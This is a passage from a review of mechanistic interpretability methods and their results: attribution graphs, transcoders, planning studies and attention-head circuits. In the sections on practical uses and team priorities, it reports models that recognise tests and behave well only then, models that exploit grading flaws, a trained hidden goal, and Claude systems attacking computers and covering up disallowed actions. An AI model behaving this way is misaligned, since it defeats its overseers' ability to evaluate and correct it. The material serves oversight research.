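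Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and examining the features active on at least one prompt of each pair. An analyst who suspects a particular inactive feature can easily trace it, because its input is still a sum of contributions even when the total is below the threshold. It is harder to know which of tens of millions of inactive features to examine. Comparing prompts requires the analyst to guess what matters, which attribution graphs were meant to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that would become active after a single ablation. Such features could also complicate perturbation tests, since they may switch on when another feature is removed and partly cancel the effect.

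### Training more faithful dictionaries

Ordinary training rewards a dictionary for matching the model's activations with few active features. Olah tried adding a penalty for differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer:

‖*J*_MLP − *J*_transcoder‖²

Calculating both matrices in full would take a lot of computation, so the method multiplies them by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same answer on average, up to a constant factor. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the feature for the repeated input but slightly distorted some of the remaining features. A transcoder might still satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah presents the method as a sign that the problem can be solved, not as a finished solution.

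For CLTs, the most direct change is to make the sparsity penalty add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors for each layer, instead of using the length of the combined vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers would then count as 9 in the penalty instead of 3. In one informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how the active features were distributed over the layers.

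Another proposal, so far untested, is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and greatly reduce the compute needed for training. For an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Features could still skip steps within those five layers.

In an ordinary CLT, each feature usually receives small contributions from many earlier features, which together can have a large effect. A sparsely connected CLT instead learns which connections to keep and sets the rest to zero on every prompt. During training it runs in two ways, once on the original model's activations and once using only the connections it has kept. A term in the loss keeps the second run close to the first, to discourage the CLT from solving the task by a different mechanism from the original model's.

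An early experiment applied this to the six-layer model Pythia-70M, with SAEs for the attention outputs. Allowing more connections lowered the reconstruction error, as expected, and many features and connections were interpretable. But a typical feature kept about 100 connections, so the result was probably not much more informative than the strongest connections of an ordinary dictionary. Many features died during training, and errors built up from layer to layer even when no connections were removed. The attention patterns still came from the original model. Memory is another obstacle, because two layers with 65,536 features each have about 4.3 billion possible connections between them.

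## What the method has found, how often it works and what it costs

The best-known results of the two-step method concern Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the CLT with 30 million features to build attribution graphs for a range of the model's behaviours. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they couldn't pick the groups that happened to give good results. They treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because the way the interventions work guarantees some of the effects on other features.

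### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin". Another path leads from Dallas to "say Austin" without going through Texas, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

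The researchers tested this by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

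They then tried to change the state the model represented. They built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found California features where the first graph had Texas features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the suppression experiments, because damaging a circuit could turn "Austin" into almost any other word. We would expect "Sacramento" only if the model combines the state it represents with the request for a capital.

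Other swaps also worked, though features for places that aren't US states sometimes had to be made much stronger to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit for states. Models other than Haiku have a similar mechanism. Birardi and Paulo swapped states in Gemma 2 2B, usually with success, and Arora and colleagues used neurons to find a similar path in Llama 3.1 8B.

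### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers 95 when given the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Ameisen and colleagues found that the model works out the answer's approximate size and last digit separately, then combines them.

The path for the last digit starts from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These activate a "6 + 9" feature, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the path for approximate size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. A third path has intermediate precision. No path gives the answer alone, but 95 is the only number ending in 5 within 5 of 92.

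The "6 + 9" feature may look like an unnecessary step, but a single feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Its input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" were active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If *f* is the feature's input before the threshold, then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both inputs on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations. This argument applies to transcoder features and ordinary neurons alike.

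The interventions mostly matched the graph. Reversing the last-digit features on either number suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the path for the approximate size mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. With the feature for "ends in 6" reversed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The 98 would fit the model replacing the missing 6 with another 9, but replacing a missing 9 with another 6 would give 92, and reversing "ends in 9" gave 91.

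When asked how it got the answer, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school rather than the one the researchers had traced. Lindsey and colleagues then traced the answer in that longer conversation and found the same features as before. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that gave it no access to its own method.

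The researchers also looked for the "6 + 9" feature in ordinary text. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the model has to add 36 and 59 to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the model predicted 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount. These examples make it much more likely that the feature represents a general step in addition rather than part of a memorised answer to "36+59". The researchers don't know how the model detects that it needs to add in such varied texts.

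A model also has to avoid giving an intermediate result as its answer. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, the "4 + 5" features promote the answer "9". But other features detect that a multiplication remains, and when these are active, the "4 + 5" features also feed a path that leads to 27.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming poem by improvising each line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model Haiku to do this. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

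Tracing the graph back from "rabbit" showed that an important part of the computation happened at the line break, before the model began the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These then promoted the "say rabbit" feature at the end of that line.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed which word the model was likely to end on, but only when they did it at the line break. That fits the graph, since the planning features were active only there.

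The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which gave the model a way to work a rabbit into a line about hunger. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose wording that led to "habit" instead. They then added "rabbit" or "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems and let the model write the whole line. The line ended on the matching word in 70 per cent of cases. In one poem, the first line ended in "light" and the original second line in "night". With the added features, the second line ended in "green" or "rabbit" and no longer rhymed, but it still made sense.

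Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the dictionary may have failed to capture its planning. The method can't easily distinguish these two possibilities.

### How planning changes with model size

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter definition of planning than earlier work. The model has to represent a future word or concept in a way that causes it to produce that word, which the paper calls forward planning. The same representation also has to cause the model to choose earlier words that suit the planned one (backward planning). Predicting a model's later words from its activations isn't enough to show planning, since anyone could do that for a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

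The simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should output "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The test covered Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always produced "a". The 4-billion and 8-billion models did progressively better, and the 14-billion model produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it.

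Being unable to work out the planned word doesn't fully explain why the smaller models failed. In a similar task, models had to choose "is" or "are" before saying how many dogs remained. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog was left, but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Multiplying them by five on prompts that a model had got wrong greatly improved its performance, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common word and a model can usually get it right without planning.

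The researchers tested whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, through some accidental similarity between their output vectors and that token. Holding all the other features constant made the effect of increasing these planning features much weaker, so they must work largely through the intermediate "say an" features. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models seem to have an early version of the mechanism. They had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

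Rhyming was harder. The researchers generated 985 first lines of couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of them with a proper rhyme. Unlike Haiku in the "rabbit" example, it usually starts the second line with little planning. Features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry then cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyming sound.

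To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. If the models also planned backwards, the earlier words of the altered line should have prepared for the new rhyme. To check this, the researchers removed the last word from both the altered line and the original, and had the models finish each while still steering them towards the new rhyme. The models succeeded about equally often with either line, so there was no clear sign of backward planning.

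The larger models do seem to plan short phrases. Some graphs contained a "say night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted features like this while models continued children's stories, the larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit. But such features appeared in a small minority of couplets.

The paper suggests that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, once they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing their prediction loss. During training, a model predicts each token from the real text before it. A model that fails to plan for "accountant" still sees the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the failure adds little to its loss. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Its results also can't show how much of the difference from Haiku is due to size, because the two kinds of model were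 also trained and tested differently.

### Models that handle images

Mazur and colleagues' attribution graphs for an image generator predicted the effects of ablations nearly as well as graphs for language models do. Errors built up in an image-recognition model when features replaced every MLP layer at once, as they do in language models. Most vision-language models pass pieces of an image to a language model as extra tokens, so the same equations apply, with the image tokens as additional starting points in the graph.

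### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this impression is hard to quantify. The estimate reflects how often they learned something interesting, not how often the graphs were correct. It also depends on the prompts they chose. It dates from March 2025 and covers one model and one dictionary.

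The published cases all come from the quarter of attempts that succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample. They treat each case as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular context, but don't claim that the mechanism is common. They add that even these cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Even one of their successes leaves out the most important step of the computation. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three graphs shared many features. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. But the features for opposites seem to lead from "small" to "large" by changing what attention heads attend to. Because the graph holds attention fixed, it identifies the features involved but can't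 explain this step.

The interventions also had to be unnaturally strong, which makes them weaker evidence of how the model normally works. The researchers had to raise the synonym features to about four times their normal activation before the answer changed, and they used six times the normal level.

### What it costs

Training the dictionary takes more compute than any other step. Draye and colleagues needed 136 GPU-hours to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. A dictionary for a much larger model needs more of every resource, but once it is trained, analysts can use it for any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues consider CLTs worth training.

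With open tools and published transcoders, the rest takes little computing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which used both, reports that its experiments took about one day on a single H200 GPU and about 3 terabytes of disk space. A GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory is enough if speed doesn't matter. University groups can therefore do this work on small and medium-sized open models. They have few transcoders for larger ones, and they can't use the method on closed models such as Claude, because it needs access to the model's activations.

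The analyst's time is harder to reduce. Someone has to label and group the nodes, form a hypothesis and design interventions, usually for each new prompt. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that learning to use the interactive display also takes a while. If a quarter of prompts give a satisfying result, an analyst has to examine about four graphs for each satisfying result. The automatic labelling and grouping methods of Birardi and Paulo and of Arora and colleagues reduce this work, but people still have to decide whether the result answers their question.

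The prompts are also short, and most of the answers are a single token. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers develop over thousands of tokens, including tool calls and long written reasoning, so there may be no single token to trace back from. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests finding a direction in activation space that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request, and tracing back from that, but notes that few have tried this.

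### Practical uses and negative results

Researchers have used learned features to audit models, but mostly without circuits. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes an exercise in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. It lists extracting such a goal among the successes of SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs can sometimes reveal worrying steps in a model's reasoning that its answer doesn't show. SHIFT used a circuit to remove an irrelevant signal from a classifier, but simpler methods could also solve that task.

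A simpler method was enough in a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well because of it. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for awareness of being tested by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8 per cent. They did this without a detailed account of how the model recognised tests. SAE features did no better than this direction.

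SAEs had other disappointing results on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a classifier built from a few interpretable features generally didn't cope better with data unlike its training data, though the team had expected it to. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and now thinks it measured progress in the wrong way. It had tried to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful but was unrealistic, and nobody could tell how useful a small improvement was. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody has thought to look for. When researchers already know what they are looking for, they do better to build a dataset for it. These results concern SAE features as tools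 for classifying and editing, so they don't directly test transcoders or attribution graphs. But they undermine a common argument for the first step, that better features would make most other work on a model's internals easier.

Some newer tools don't trace circuits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. This is the same idea as an SAE, with text in place of the list of active features. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention it. The researchers confirmed these findings by other means. This is a clear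 practical use on a real model, but the descriptions show what an activation contains, not how the model computed it.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task on current models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as rewriting the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. It uses more complicated methods only when these fail.

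One reason was the team's disappointment that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach and that the approximation errors of learned dictionaries showed no sign of going away. Backup mechanisms also make the results of interventions hard to interpret. The behaviours that now matter most involve large models acting over many steps in complex environments, where most existing techniques work poorly.

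The other reason was that newer models show behaviours that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in grading, so researchers can study these problems directly. The team also noticed that the field's practical successes had come from partial understanding, as with Sonnet 4.5.

It called ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argued that an additional researcher would usually achieve more elsewhere, but it did not claim that such work was useless or should stop. The argument depends partly on the team's goals, because the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that very advanced AI arrives in two to five. Someone who expects it to take longer, or who mainly wants to understand neural networks, has less reason to follow the advice, though the team would still want them to check their ideas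 against objective tests.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed CLTs and attribution graphs, reported a similar shift on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but that over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at levels of abstraction other than individual features and circuits.

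One reason Lindsey gives is a growing need to investigate real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of its context influenced it.

Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that read activations directly could catch problems that the written reasoning doesn't show, and they don't necessarily need a circuit. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads out concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that more reliably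 finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. On the Dallas question, that would mean finding "Texas" without building a graph.

### The case for continuing

The best argument for the longer programme is that simpler methods usually require researchers to know what they are looking for. For example, they can't write a pair of contrasting prompts to test for a mechanism they haven't thought of. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes, but concluded from the graph that it plans them in advance. Google DeepMind's team also counts this finding among the field's real successes, along with the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place.

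As models do more reasoning without writing it down, understanding their mechanisms also becomes more important. Finding "Texas" in the activations shows that the model represents the state, but not whether it used the state to reach its answer. The graph and the swap with California provide evidence about whether it did. The addition example shows that a model's own explanation can be wrong even when the model has no apparent reason to mislead.

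Two of the main obstacles may also become smaller. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, which would avoid the reconstruction errors of a second model. Cammarata also proposes using AI agents to run experiments on a large scale, which would save analysts time. Neither change alone would explain attention or make a long sequence of actions easy to trace.

The longer programme can still be judged by results, as Google DeepMind's team asks, because the team accepts tests of understanding as well as commercial applications and safety products. One such test is to use an explanation to find the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving its user. A circuit that made such predictions reliably, on behaviours that matter and better than a simpler method, would justify considerable training and analysis.

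## Comparison with circuits of attention heads and MLP layers

Before learned features were available, researchers traced circuits in language models using whole attention heads and whole MLP layers as components, and many still do. Researchers have applied both this approach and the feature-based one to the same behaviour of the same small model, which makes it possible to compare what each finds and misses.

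### From a task to a circuit

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure that many component studies share:

1. Choose a behaviour, write prompts that produce it, and choose a score that measures it.
2. Decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers.
3. Patch each component or connection with its activation from a contrasting prompt that lacks the behaviour. Keep the ones that change the score and discard the rest.

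The analyst then works out what each remaining component does, often by looking at where a head attends and which tokens its output promotes.

### The indirect-object circuit

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across such prompts, the model gives the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

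Their contrasting prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names. No name appeared twice, so nothing in the sentence pointed to one answer.

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it can't show whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits. Next, they looked for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and continued backwards in this way. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

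| Class | Where the heads attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | From the last token to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | From the last token to the names | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | From the last token to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
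| Induction heads | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Send much the same signal by another route |
| Previous token heads | From the token after the first "John" back to it | Give the induction heads something to match |
| Backup name movers | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

The main mechanism works by elimination. Heads at the second "John" detect the repetition, the S-inhibition heads carry that information to the last token, and the name movers then attend mostly to the name that isn't repeated.

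Separate experiments support these labels. Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names in general by calculating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had already described induction heads. In the Aunt Sally example, a previous token head marks "Sally" as the token that came after "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, an induction head attends to a token with that mark and copies it. Researchers can identify such heads by running the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where little besides the repetition helps predict the next token. In the indirect-object circuit, however, these heads mainly supply the position of the first "John", which the S-inhibition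 heads pass on. An analyst who assumed that an induction head always predicts the next token by copying would have misread this circuit.

The circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference when every other head was set to its average on the contrasting prompts. This figure is a share of the full model's score, without the correction for an empty circuit that is applied to SAE circuits.

Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. They performed alike when the heads were chosen at random or by class, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's whole effect. The circuit is therefore missing part of the mechanism, and redundancy makes that part hard to find. Ablating all the name movers at once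 lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over.

The study also left the MLP layers largely unexplained. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little damage, but ablating all of them together destroyed the behaviour.

The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it answer wrongly more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

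### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces the value of each incoming connection, one at a time, with the value from the contrasting prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. On the "greater than" task described below, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

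The results depend heavily on the patching method. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it patched in activations from contrasting inputs, but recovered the correct circuit perfectly when it patched in zeros. An analyst studying an unfamiliar circuit wouldn't know which method to trust.

ACDC is also slow because it needs a new run of the model for every connection it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaces these runs with the gradient estimate that SAE circuits also use. Its method, edge attribution patching, simultaneously estimates the effect of patching each connection and keeps the connections with the largest effects, regardless of sign.

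Edge attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effects of patching, matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But its individual estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the actual effects of patching. A rough ranking seems to be enough to find most of the right connections. Syed and colleagues suggest using the fast method first and then running ACDC on the remaining connections.

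Both papers evaluate their methods mostly by agreement with circuits that people found. One of these, the indirect-object circuit, is known to be incomplete, so an algorithm could score lower for finding a real part of the circuit that people missed.

### Three accounts of "greater than"

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 32. Researchers have analysed this behaviour in terms of attention heads and MLP layers, with a transcoder, and with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

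Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, scored the model by adding the probabilities of all years later than the start year and subtracting those of all other years. The average score was 81.7 per cent. In their contrasting prompts, the start year ended in 01, so a component that promotes years after the start year promotes everything after 01, including many wrong answers.

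Path patching showed that a few heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11, the last four of the model's 12 layers, then use it. MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years above the start year, and MLP 11 promotes roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8 works mainly through the later layers. Blocking its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for its indirect paths.

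When everything outside this circuit received the 01 prompt, the score was still 72.7 per cent, about nine tenths of the original. Giving the 01 prompt to the circuit instead lowered the score to −36.6 per cent, so the model favoured wrong years.

Hanna and colleagues had to examine individual neurons to find out how an MLP layer makes the comparison. Most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 had almost no direct effect on the task. No single neuron could do the whole comparison, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed output vector, while the set of correct years changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of "greater than".

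Dunefsky and colleagues traced the output for one prompt back through transcoder features. They reached features of MLP layer 10 that received their input through head 1 of layer 9. The component circuit also included that head, so the two methods agree on this path.

They then ran 100 prompts with different start years and selected the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. Each of the top features responds to start years in a certain range and promotes the years that follow. Transcoder features also write fixed vectors, so it makes sense that the model would need several of them. The weights alone supported this account. First-layer features for two-digit numbers had some of the strongest connections to these features through the layer-9 head, although such numbers make up only about 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. As described earlier, a few features did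 what otherwise took many more neurons, but the full transcoder performed worse than the layer it replaced.

For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small. It built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. It then tested about 100 start years to see which answers each feature promotes.

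Some features promote large numbers, as expected. Others have no clear counterpart in the earlier studies. One responds to odd start years and promotes even answers. In ordinary text, it is active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of five.

| | Components | Transcoder | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How units were chosen | Path patching with 01 prompts | One traced prompt, then variation over 100 prompts | Strongest edges on one prompt |
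| How the start year reaches the end | Several heads, including head 1 of layer 9 | Head 1 of layer 9 | Not studied in detail |
| How the model favours later years | MLP layers 8 to 11 together | Features for ranges of years in layer 10 | Broad features, very narrow ones, and features for parity and multiples of five |
| Main test | Patching everything else, then the circuit | Keeping only a few features of layer 10 | No interventions reported |

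The component study's score couldn't have revealed the parity feature, because it adds up the probabilities of all the later years and wouldn't change if probability moved from odd later years to even ones. The CLT gives no measure of how much of the behaviour its features explain. A next experiment would be to subtract the parity feature's output in the original model and see whether even years become less likely.

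The accounts also conflict. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found depend on the start year, but the CLT feature with the strongest edge to "18" promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. It would still promote 62 if the start year were 90. Other CLT features are extremely narrow, including one that affects the answer only when the start year is 11. A feature that ranked fourteenth of 137 promotes small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task.

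Goodfire suggests that selecting features on a single prompt may have included distractors, and that averaging over prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is also inaccurate, and its most likely next token matched the model's only 59 per cent of the time.

Going by their numbers, all nine features that Goodfire displays read at layers 7 to 9, whereas MLP layer 10 has a large direct effect in the original model. CLT features can write to later layers, so these features may do computation that the original model does in layer 10. That would be an example of the skipped steps discussed earlier, but the nine features are weak evidence because they were picked by hand.

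The component circuit is the most reliable of the three for identifying which parts of GPT-2 small produce the behaviour, because Hanna and colleagues tested the whole circuit on the original model. The transcoder gives the clearest description of what happens inside layer 10. The CLT's new features are best treated as hypotheses to test.

### What components show well

An analyst can patch attention heads and MLP layers without first training a dictionary. Patching them introduces no reconstruction error, so none of the computation is left in error nodes. A component circuit can still be incomplete, but the parts it omits are known components of the model that the analyst can test.

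Component analysis also helps explain where heads attend. Most of the indirect-object circuit controls where the name mover heads attend. An attribution graph with frozen attention would probably show an edge from "Mary" to the output but not why the heads attend to "Mary", as happened with "Sally". Feature pairs can recover such explanations, but component analysis included the S-inhibition heads, which help direct this attention, from the start.

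For some behaviours, a head is a better unit than a feature. A single induction head can copy any token, but a dictionary splits this behaviour into many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such features in one two-layer model, each for a particular token, such as "'board' comes next by induction".

### What they leave out

The main weakness of components is that knowing one matters reveals little about what it computes. The component study found that MLP layer 9 matters for "greater than", but had to examine output patterns and neurons to learn what the layer does.

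Features can be much more informative than whole attention heads or MLP layers. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small does without reading any text that activates it. They traced its inputs back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations with several references. The texts that activate the feature confirmed this. They could not have guessed it from knowing only that an MLP layer was involved.

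Heads are also polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues read the ten SAE features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate relies on human judgement and on the SAEs being right, but it is consistent with researchers finding many jobs for individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same SAEs helped explain why GPT-2 small has so many apparently redundant induction heads. Some mostly act when a long stretch of text repeats and others when only a short one does, though both kinds are called induction heads.

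A circuit of attention heads and MLP layers describes what those components do on one set of prompts. If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of these circuits might be no easier to understand than the model.

### Do component circuits carry over to other tasks?

Defenders of component analysis reply that models reuse their circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) finds the indirect-object circuit again in the larger GPT-2 medium, then studies a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. Both this task and the indirect-object task require the model to pick one item from earlier in the text and copy it, though they look unrelated.

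Of the 32 most important heads for the colour task, 25 were also among the most important for indirect objects. The main difference was in what directed the attention of the name movers, which copy colours in this task. Other heads directed it towards the right object, while the inhibition heads were active but sent an unclear signal. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the indirect-object circuit, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the same mechanism can serve both tasks.

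However, they chose the second task because they expected it to need a similar process. They note that the "greater than" circuit shares essentially no heads or head behaviours with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

Hanna and colleagues found that the model reused its "greater than" circuit on other prompts, but imperfectly. With only that circuit left intact, the model kept 88.9 per cent of its performance on a price range ("ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17") but 67.8 per cent on a rising list of years. Adding one MLP layer and two heads to the circuit raised the second figure to 90.3 per cent. The model also used the circuit where it shouldn't have, predicting a later year for a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". It failed to use the circuit for "1732 is smaller than 17", where it would have helped.

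These mistakes are evidence for the defenders, since a circuit that carries over to the wrong prompts isn't just a description of the original dataset. But *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which reviews several such studies, concludes that researchers should not assume either that a circuit will carry over to a new setting or that it will fail to.

Component circuits can also contain many heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies 67 heads in its detailed account of how a model uses labelled examples in its prompt to label a new item. When only these heads kept their normal outputs at the token where the model answers, the model performed no better than when a random set of 67 heads, or no heads, kept theirs. Adding 12 more heads raised performance to about 60 per cent of the original margin.

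### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

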